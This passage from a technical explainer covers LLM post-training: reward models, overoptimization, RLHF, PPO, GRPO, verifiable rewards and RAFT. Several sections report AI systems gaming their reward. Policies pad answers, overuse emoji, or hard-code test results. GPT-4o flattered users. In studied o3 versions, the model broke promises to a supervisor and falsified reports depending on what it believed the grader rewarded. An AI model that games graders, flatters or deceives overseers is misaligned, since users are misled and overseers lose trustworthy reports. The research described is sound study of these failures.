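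The constant b depends on the model and task. If b were 4, 16 times as much data would double the score, whereas LIMA's helpfulness grades did not change over a 16-fold increase. The researchers sorted the wrong answers by type of error and found that about 100 examples were enough to fix most formatting errors. Reasoning errors kept falling as they added more examples.

They also found that fine-tuning can add knowledge. They trained Llama 3 8B on 100 news events that happened after its original training data ended. Its accuracy on questions that required using one of these facts to find another rose from 12% to 37%. The accuracy of a copy they had first trained to answer in steps rose from 27% to 55%. This doesn't contradict the hypothesis outright, because the hypothesis says only that models learn "almost entirely" in pretraining, but it shows that pretraining doesn't set a fixed limit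 on what a model knows.

Lambert goes further and calls the hypothesis wrong. He agrees that a few thousand examples can transform a model's style and its scores on chat evaluations, but these gains do not always carry over to harder tasks. He says this is why Meta would not train its Llama chat models on LIMA's data alone. His main counterexample is reinforcement learning on math problems. A base model trained this way learns to write out long chains of reasoning and scores higher on a range of reasoning tests. The model's writing and its ability to solve problems improve together, so it makes little sense to call the change mere style.

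A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the model already had the ability and that reinforcement learning only brought it out. Without definitions of "capability" and "superficial", almost any result can fit either view.

### Measuring the claim in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition. They ask how much information someone would have to add to a model to make it good at a task, and measure this by the length of a computer program:

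C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ is the score to reach, θ is the model's weights, and P_θ is a program that can use those weights. The complexity C is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score. The hypothesis is that, with a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

Under this definition, the earlier kinds of evidence can be compared on one scale. A program can contain a prompt, as in URIAL; compressed training examples and code to fine-tune the model on them, as in LIMA; or an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights. If LIMA's 750,000 tokens compressed to 2 or 3 bits each, the data would take up roughly 190 to 280 kilobytes.

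No one can compute the shortest program for certain, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many programs and recorded the best score at each length. A program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of an image file, was enough for strong performance on some tasks. The pretrained Olmo 3 32B, an open model, scored 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of that size and 72.2% with one of only 545 bytes. None of the three pretrained models they tested scored above 29.6% without a program. In English-to-French translation, a 499-byte program raised the smaller Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU.

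However, pretrained models often needed much longer programs to reach their best scores. Olmo 3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes on GSM8K, and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. The SmolLM3 figure is probably far too high, since a program that stored the training data and repeated the fine-tuning would be much shorter. After post-training, both models scored higher and needed programs that were orders of magnitude shorter, with almost no gain beyond about 1.25 kilobytes. Shorter programs may have been enough partly because the developers had included training data for GSM8K and the instruction-following test in post-training.

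These measurements support the hypothesis's claim that a model's abilities come from pretraining. A 545-byte program is far too short to contain a method for solving word problems in English, so nearly all of that method must already be in the pretrained weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also argue that the power law is consistent with the hypothesis, which doesn't require a few examples to produce the highest possible score, because a higher score can need a longer program.

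But with that answer, the researchers concede much of what the critics were arguing. They no longer claim that a small dataset is enough for any level of performance, and they decline to say how short a program must be to count as superficial. Their measure also leaves out the work of finding the program, so an adapter counts only by its own size, even if it was trained on all 395,000 math examples in their dataset. The critics' results are therefore the better guide for a developer deciding how much data to collect. They show that a few hundred good examples can get the format right, while harder skills keep improving with more.

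## Reward models: turning human comparisons into a score

A reward model learns from both the preferred and the rejected answer in a comparison, whereas instruction tuning and LIMA learn only from answers that someone picked as good. RLHF, RAFT and RRHF normally use a reward model to score answers, while DPO puts the formula used to train reward models into the policy's loss.

### Collecting comparisons

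Comparing two answers is easier than writing a good one, which requires getting every part right. Many people who could never write a decent sonnet can say which of two they would rather read. Comparisons also avoid disagreements about how to use a rating scale, since two labelers may disagree about whether an answer deserves 6 or 7 out of 10 but still agree that it is better than the other.

The advantage shrinks when mistakes are hard to see. Choosing between two proofs, for example, can take as much expertise as writing one.

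For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Most of the answers came from SFT models, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, each answer could come up eight times in one pass through the data, and the reward model overfitted. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, so the network scored each answer only once.

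### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from noisy choice. A person perceives each answer's reward plus some random error and picks whichever total is larger. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the formula above comes out exactly.

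In the running example, A has a true reward of 2 and D has −1. The gap is 3, so the predicted probability that people prefer A to D is σ(3) = 0.95. The gap between A and B is only 1, so the probability that people prefer A to B is 0.73.

To train the reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They then minimize

L_RM = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

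over the preference pairs. If the network starts by giving A and D equal scores, the loss on a pair where A won is 0.69. With a gap of 3 in A's favor it falls to 0.05, and with the same gap in D's favor it would be 3.05. Each step pushes the two scores apart with a force of one minus the predicted probability, so confident correct predictions hardly change.

A single comparison doesn't show how much better the winner was, but the amount of disagreement across many comparisons does. If 95 of 100 people prefer A to D, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(95/5), or about 2.9. If all 100 prefer A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best.

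Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding 10 to every reward in the example gives 12, 11, 10 and 9, and every predicted preference stays the same. As Zeng and colleagues note, the data therefore don't determine a unique reward function unless someone fixes the reward of a reference answer. The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 5 on one prompt and 2 on another doesn't mean the first answer is better. For this reason, Dong and colleagues mainly rank answers to the same prompt in RAFT. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

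### How often reward models agree with people

The simplest test of a reward model is to hold back some pairs from training and count how often it scores the chosen answer higher. Guessing would get 50%. The first row below comes from OpenAI's own comparisons, and the other two come from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a public collection of over 100,000 pairs.

| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
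|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 6 billion parameters | 72.4% |
| RAFT, 3 billion parameters | 75.48% |
| The model RRHF used, 6 billion parameters | 68.49% |

The accuracy of InstructGPT's reward model fell to 69.6% on labelers whose choices were not in the training data. Dong and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model that reached 81.73%. They ran out of memory when they tried to use it with PPO, the reinforcement learning baseline in their paper, so they used the smaller one instead.

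These numbers look better when compared with how often people agree with each other. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. On the Anthropic data, the figure is only about 63%, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). A reward model can match the labels more often than labelers match each other because it can learn the majority view. For example, if each labeler picks the more popular answer 80% of the time, two labelers agree on 68% of pairs, while a model that always picks the popular answer matches 80% of the labels.

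Wang and colleagues think the single score is part of the problem. An answer that half of readers love and half dislike can get the same middling score as one that everyone finds mediocre. Their reward model produces a distribution of possible scores for each answer, which tends to split into separate peaks where annotators disagree more.

Newer benchmarks try to avoid disputed preferences by using pairs where one answer is demonstrably better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can find the one good answer among four, so guessing gets 25%. The "ties" questions, such as naming a color of the rainbow, have several right answers and are scored separately. The table gives the results for the best model the paper lists, a trained reward model with 8 billion parameters, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge.

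| Skill | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Math | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Reward models are weak at judging whether a response follows precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. A reward model that misses a third of the violations will reward a policy for some of them.

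Reward models have improved faster at ignoring superficial style. *RM-Bench* (2024) includes hard pairs in which the wrong answer has more impressive formatting or detail. The leading reward models of 2024 scored around 50% on these, and one scored 89.0% on easy pairs but 46.6% on hard ones. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a newer model trained with a set of 40 million preference pairs scored 93.5% on the hard pairs.

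Agreement with real users has not improved nearly as clearly. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models' choices between chatbot answers with people's choices, excluding ties. The public model picked the answer people preferred 57% of the time on coding and 71% on math, while the proprietary model did so 74% of the time on coding and 88% on math. Even a strong general model has difficulty when the better answer depends on who is asking. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored below 76% in every domain.

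A reward model's good benchmark score also doesn't guarantee good training results. Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark scores tracked results well when the reward model only picked from a set of finished answers. But in reinforcement learning, results could drop sharply if the reward model and the policy came from different model families, regardless of the reward model's score.

### Optimizing an imperfect score

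Held-out pairs test a reward model on ordinary answers, but training pushes the language model toward the highest-scoring answers, where the reward model's errors do the most harm. The same problem occurs even in *best-of-K*, the simplest way to use a reward model, which samples K answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose the model in the running example also gives a fifth answer, E, one time in a hundred, and the other four keep their relative proportions. E is as bad as D, with a true reward of −1. The reward model scores the other four answers correctly but gives E a 3.

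| K | Average score from the reward model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1.99 | 1.39 |
| 64 | 2.47 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 2.92 | −0.77 |

At first, extra samples mostly produce A, but later they mostly produce E. The reward model's score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady improvement.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in real language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Using human judgements would have taken an enormous number of labels, so they substituted InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies while tracking the gold model's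 score.

They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-K, the divergence is approximately log K − (K − 1)/K, which is 0.6 for K = 4 and 10 for K = 60,000. Two curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-K: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α captures the early gain and β the later damage, and both depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-K curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the other at d = e^(α/β − 1). Beyond each peak, the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising. The researchers had guessed the best-of-K formula from data up to K = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to K = 60,000.

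Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but over-optimized by about the same amount. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from the starting model than best-of-K did for the same gain, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

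RLHF relies on the KL penalty, but in these experiments the penalty only stopped the policy earlier along the same curve and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Random error alone doesn't explain why the gold score falls instead of leveling off. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy score is real, and the true reward never goes down. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where patterns it learned no longer hold.

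Dong and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with both RAFT and PPO, so replacing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on selected samples doesn't remove the problem. A more accurate proxy made the problem much milder. In an early RAFT run, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with emoji and the # sign, and the policy soon began using both throughout its answers. RRHF had a similar failure when its model generated new answers during training.

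How far a policy can safely move from its starting model also depends on the amount of comparison data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found that the best achievable gold score grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the score were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow only with log M.

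The finding of slow growth seems reliable, since formulas with faster growth fitted much worse. The exact formula is less certain, because plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues enlarged their datasets by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Part of the benefit of more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts.

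### Length and flattery

The link between length and quality is a common example of a pattern that stops holding. Longer answers are often more informative, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself. A policy trained against that model then pads its answers. Gao and colleagues report that in other InstructGPT experiments, policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

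A more accurate reward model would fix that, but not errors in the human judgements themselves. An experiment with a gold model can't reveal those errors because it treats the gold model's labels as the truth. Gao and colleagues mention an early case in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and the hand learned to look as if it was grasping the ball without doing so. The equivalent in a chatbot is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, even a reward model that predicts approval perfectly will reward agreement.

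OpenAI ran into this on April 25, 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Offline evaluations and tests with a small share of users had looked good, and OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company did not publish experiments that would separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

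### Replacing the human judge

A language model can compare or score the answers in place of a person, and the rest of the pipeline can stay the same. Developers can also give the model written principles to judge by. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, a model chose which of two answers better followed a stated principle, and those choices supplied the harmlessness data for a reward model. People then influence training mainly by writing the principles instead of labeling each pair.

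Yuan and colleagues used RRHF to train a model called Wombat. They collected answers to Alpaca's prompts from ChatGPT, text-davinci-003, LLaMA and Alpaca, and had ChatGPT score them. On 80 test questions, Wombat scored 612 points against 574 for a version of Alpaca fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers alone. This suggests that ChatGPT's scores provided useful training information beyond its answers, although Wombat's training data also included answers from more sources. Wombat scored lower than ChatGPT in their comparison, 548 to 669, mainly because its logical reasoning was weaker.

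AI judges are now about as accurate as the best trained reward models. In *Skill-RM* (2026), a judge built on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 85.0 on RewardBench 2, just above Skywork's 84.1, while one built on a 122-billion-parameter version scored 82.9. AI judges are cheaper than people and can apply the same instructions to millions of answers. But a policy can exploit their mistakes, as it can with any other reward model. And because one judge may label the whole dataset, its biases don't average out as those of many labelers might.

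## RLHF: training against the reward model with reinforcement learning

In RLHF, the policy generates its own answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Because nobody has to supply a correct answer, the model can become better than its demonstrations, but it can also learn unintended behavior.

### From Atari games to InstructGPT

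Christiano and colleagues did the 2017 work on simulated robots and Atari games, using human comparisons of short video clips. Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2019, for continuing a text in a given style and for summarization, and Stiennon and colleagues developed the summarization work further in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues followed the procedure of those two language papers to make InstructGPT, in three stages:

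| Stage | What people supplied | Training prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrations | 13,000 | Starting policy, also used as the reference model |
| Reward modeling | Rankings of answers | 33,000 | Reward model |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts only | 31,000 | InstructGPT |

The SFT stage ran for 16 epochs. The model's predictions of held-out demonstrations got worse after the first epoch, but its reward scores and human ratings kept improving. LIMA later found a similar pattern. The third stage needed no human labels because the reward model scored the outputs.

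Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. The SFT model ranked between the prompted GPT-3 and InstructGPT, so demonstrations and reinforcement learning each contributed to the improvement. Labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

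InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3 on tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only what is in the prompt (21% of the time, compared with 41%). It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, rather than with human values in general.

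Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some older benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The researchers called this an "alignment tax". Their remedy, PPO-ptx, adds a term to the objective that raises the log-probability of ordinary pretraining text:

maximize: expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · (average log-probability of pretraining text)

The weight γ sets how much the extra term counts. PPO-ptx greatly reduced the losses without making labelers like the answers less. "InstructGPT" usually refers to models trained with PPO-ptx.

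### The best possible policy

Without the pretraining term, this is the objective from the start of the report, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. It has an exact solution, which Zeng and colleagues trace to older economic models of choice:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

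To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*.

In the running example with β = 1, the four products are 0.10 × e² = 0.74, 0.20 × e = 0.54, 0.30 and 0.40 × e⁻¹ = 0.15. They add up to 1.73, so A gets 0.74/1.73 = 0.43. Here are the best policies for several values of β:

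| β | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.69 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

At β = 1, the probability of B rises from 0.20 to 0.31 because the reward model gives B a good score too, whereas SFT on answer A lowered it. Comparisons determine the rewards only up to an added constant, but this constant doesn't affect the result because the extra factor it introduces cancels in Z.

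The formula applies in the same way to mistaken rewards. Answer E from the last section was as bad as D, but the reward model gave it a 3. If E starts with a probability of 1%, the best policy raises it to about 10% at β = 1 and about 36% at β = 0.5.

π* is easy to compute by hand for four answers, but Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows more than 10⁵¹⁰ answers of 100 tokens. Summing over all of them to get Z is infeasible, so RLHF approaches the optimum gradually by sampling answers and adjusting the policy.

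### One iteration of PPO

PPO, the algorithm Ouyang and colleagues used, repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer.
3. The program subtracts a KL charge, β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for the answer and the reference model's. It calculates the charge token by token.
4. The value model predicts how much reward to expect. The actual result minus this prediction is the *advantage*.
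5. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, within limits.

Suppose that partway through training in the running example, with β = 1, the policy has the probabilities in the second column below. The average reward after the KL penalty is 0.29, and we assume the value model predicts this correctly.

| Answer | Current probability | Reward | KL charge | Reward after charge | Advantage |
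|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 2 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 | −0.18 | 0.18 | −0.11 |
| D | 0.30 | −1 | −0.29 | −0.71 | −1.00 |

A's probability has doubled since the start, so A receives the largest penalty. C and D have become less likely than under the reference model, so they receive a small bonus. A's penalty keeps growing as A becomes more likely, until the policy reaches π*, where every answer has the same adjusted reward, about 0.55. All the advantages are then zero, so training no longer changes the policy.

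The limits in step 5 come from *clipping*. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability when the answer was sampled. For each token, PPO maximizes

min(ρ · advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · advantage)

where clip replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest end of it. A typical ε is 0.2. If we treat each answer as a single token, A can rise from 0.20 to 0.24, after which raising it further no longer increases the objective. Developers want such a limit because they often make several updates from one batch of answers, and the advantages become less accurate as the policy moves away from the one that wrote them.

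Clipping is a crude limit, though, because it depends on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, not on how much probability moves. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two changes. Raising a rare token from 0.00001 to 0.001 moves hardly any probability, but the ratio is 100, so PPO clips it. Lowering a common token from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19 percentage points, but the ratio is 0.808, so PPO doesn't clip it. Clipping the first change slows learning, and allowing the second can make training unstable. In the paper's experiments on difficult math problems, training was faster and more stable when the limit applied to the estimated shift in the whole distribution instead.

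They also point out that large systems usually sample with one program and compute updates with another. Small numerical differences between the two programs produce slightly different probabilities even when the weights are identical, so most "on-policy" training of language models is, strictly speaking, a little off-policy from the first update.

### Why PPO is expensive

All four models in this loop have to be in memory. For the largest InstructGPT, the policy and reference model had 175 billion parameters each, and the reward model and value model had 6 billion each. At two bytes per parameter, those 362 billion parameters take up 724 gigabytes. Training the policy and value model also requires storing gradients and optimizer state, which take up several times as much memory as the two models themselves.

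RLHF is slow as well as memory-intensive, because the policy has to generate its answers one token at a time during training. The value model also has to learn while the policy it describes keeps changing. Ouyang and colleagues kept the reward model at 6 billion parameters partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the value model. *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced LLMs* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the procedure "complex and often unstable". These problems led researchers to look for simpler methods in 2023.

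### GRPO: a group average in place of the value model

In 2024, researchers at DeepSeek simplified the reinforcement learning step with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipped update but drops the value model. GRPO instead samples several answers to each prompt from the policy and uses their average reward as the baseline.

Suppose the starting model in the running example writes D, C, D and A. Ignoring the KL penalty, the rewards are −1, 0, −1 and 2, with an average of 0. Standard GRPO divides each reward's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, here 1.22, so the advantages are −0.82, 0, −0.82 and 1.63. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. A good value model could indicate which part of an answer helped, but GRPO doesn't use one. This may matter little in practice, since Qi and colleagues describe value models for language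 as expensive to train and often noisy.

If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. An update also can't reinforce the best answer, A, until it has been sampled. A has a probability of 0.10 at the start, so 66% of groups of four don't contain it.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained very small language models on puzzles where the right action was sometimes rare. Each run learned the action everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of whether a run would learn it was the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success, and with about 35 such groups, the chance was even. For an action that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, reaching that number takes about 4,400 groups of eight attempts. The figure of 35 changed with the learning rate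 and model size, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters, so it isn't a rule for large models. The result still illustrates why developers usually begin with SFT, which can make a useful behavior common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

### Verifiable rewards

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, such as by comparing it with the known solution to a math problem or running code against tests. The reward can then be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, without a reward model or human comparisons. A developer who combines these *verifiable rewards* with GRPO and omits the KL penalty needs to keep only the policy in memory.

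For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in early 2025, DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without any SFT. The model's score on the 2024 AIME math contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and taking the most common of many answers raised it to 86.7%. However, its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, since the reward depended on the result and not on whether a person could follow the reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek added supervised examples before the reinforcement learning.

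A verifiable reward avoids the errors of a learned reward model, but it covers only what the check measures. A program that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers can pass every test without solving the problem. The tact of a condolence letter also can't be checked this way, so developers still need reward models or AI judges for much of what assistants do.

By 2026, PPO's clipped update was still standard, but many methods no longer used a value model. Qi and colleagues call PPO the "de facto standard" for reinforcement learning on language models, but they define it by its clipped loss and so count GRPO as a variant. They also describe methods without a value model as common.

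Developers are still adjusting the reinforcement learning step. *Avalon-M1* (2026) compares GRPO with GKPO, a variant that limits how negative an advantage can become. It lists 147 training environments with 2.2 million tasks. About a third of the environments are in software, and the rest are in fields such as finance and healthcare. The training program samples an environment less often once the model's performance there levels off, which avoids using computation on groups of answers that all score alike.

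### Learning to please the grader

A model that gets a high reward may have learned the intended behavior, or it may have learned to work out what the grader will reward and produce that. Researchers call the second *reward-seeking*, which is different from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could hard-code the results of unit tests but refrains only because it reasons that a grader would catch it. This model is reward-seeking without reward hacking, and its behavior is fine as long as it expects a competent grader.

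A reward-seeking model is hard to identify because it behaves like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another, and the other copy's documents swapped the two styles. If both copies follow the grader, the model is reward-seeking. The researchers used fine-tuning because a capable model may recognize claims in a prompt as a test. They included both the grader's and the users' preferences because models that learned only one tended to assume that everyone shared it.

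They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, covering three harmless coding style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the others. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two.

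The team then repeated the experiment with honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

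In each case, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version had broken the promise at nearly the same high rate before this fine-tuning, so most of its gap comes from the copy that became honest when it learned that honesty was rewarded. This is less alarming than a model that starts lying on cue, but it suggests the late version's honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

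Højmark and colleagues checked the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that they had trained to please the grader, users or leadership. The method usually identified which group a version was trained to please, although the user-pleasing version still slightly favored the grader on three of four tests. Another version, which the safety organization Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, was much more responsive to the grader than the original model, with an average gap of 86 percentage points instead of 33.

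But all the evidence of an increase during training comes from one run. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported a course project that tried the same test on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the effect did not replicate. Olmo 3 is probably smaller than o3, and the amount and kind of training differed, so both results can be right. The Olmo 3 result does show that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't always produce a measurable reward-seeker.

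### Why traits spread during training

Suppose 1% of a model's answers have some trait, such as reasoning about the grader, and that the trait adds 1 to the reward of any answer. The formula for π* implies that the best policy multiplies the odds of the trait by exp(1/β), even if nobody intended the trait or noticed it. At β = 1, the trait's share grows to only 2.7%, but at β = 0.1 it grows to 99.6%.

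Real training stops well short of the optimum, so the speed of change matters too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics, in which a behavior spreads according to how common it already is and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. Average reward rises at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of rewards within a group of answers, and levels off as the answers become equally good. After fitting one constant to a single run, the developers predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. They also predicted how much changes to the reward would suppress misbehavior, so developers can use the same equation when removing a trait.

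Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that making training more varied, while keeping total compute the same, will favor strategies that work across many environments. Working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on every kind of task, whereas a trick for one kind of coding test earns reward only on that kind of test and gets less practice as other tasks replace those tests.

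*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Developers add variety so that abilities carry over to new tasks. If the prediction holds for real models, that variety would also encourage reward-seeking.

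## RAFT: keeping the best sampled answers and training on them

RAFT samples several answers to each prompt, keeps only the best one, and fine-tunes the model on it with the SFT loss. Reinforcement learning instead uses every sampled answer, making each one more or less likely according to its advantage. Best-of-K sampling can improve answers without any training, but the model must generate K samples for every answer it gives. RAFT does the extra sampling during training, so the finished model needs only one sample per answer.

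### The loop

Dong and colleagues repeat three steps until the average reward stops rising:

1. Draw a batch of b prompts and sample K answers to each from the current model.
2. Score the answers with the reward model and keep the best one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the current model on the b kept answers, then start again with the updated model.

The language experiments used b = 2,048 and K = 8, 16 or 32, and each round of fine-tuning made two passes through the kept answers. A third setting, the sampling temperature, controls how varied the K answers are. If it is too high, the model starts to produce random symbols. A fourth, optional setting is the weight β of a KL penalty. RAFT subtracts this penalty, the same one used in PPO, from each score before ranking the answers.

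Only text and scores pass from one step to the next, so a program can keep just one model in memory at a time. It can save the sampled answers, unload the policy, load the reward model to score them, and then reload the policy for fine-tuning. Saving the answers also lets developers inspect the data before training on it. In the early run that rewarded emoji, the researchers noticed that the kept answers were becoming less varied, and they cleaned or deleted the affected ones.

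Without the KL penalty, only the order of the rewards matters. Raising A's reward from 2 to 200 would change nothing, and the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores has no effect either. RAFT is also less sensitive to noise than PPO. When Dong and colleagues added random errors to the rewards, PPO learned much more slowly and ended with a lower true reward, while RAFT with K = 32 hardly changed. Even with noisy rewards, the answer chosen from 32 is usually a good one. However, RAFT treats a large improvement the same as a trivial one.

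### RAFT on the four answers

If the model in the running example samples D, C, D and A, as in the GRPO calculation, RAFT keeps A. A gradient step of size 1 then raises A's probability from 0.10 to 0.27, as it did when a person wrote A as a demonstration. When a group doesn't contain A, RAFT usually trains on B, and in the 2.6% of groups that are all D, it trains on D.

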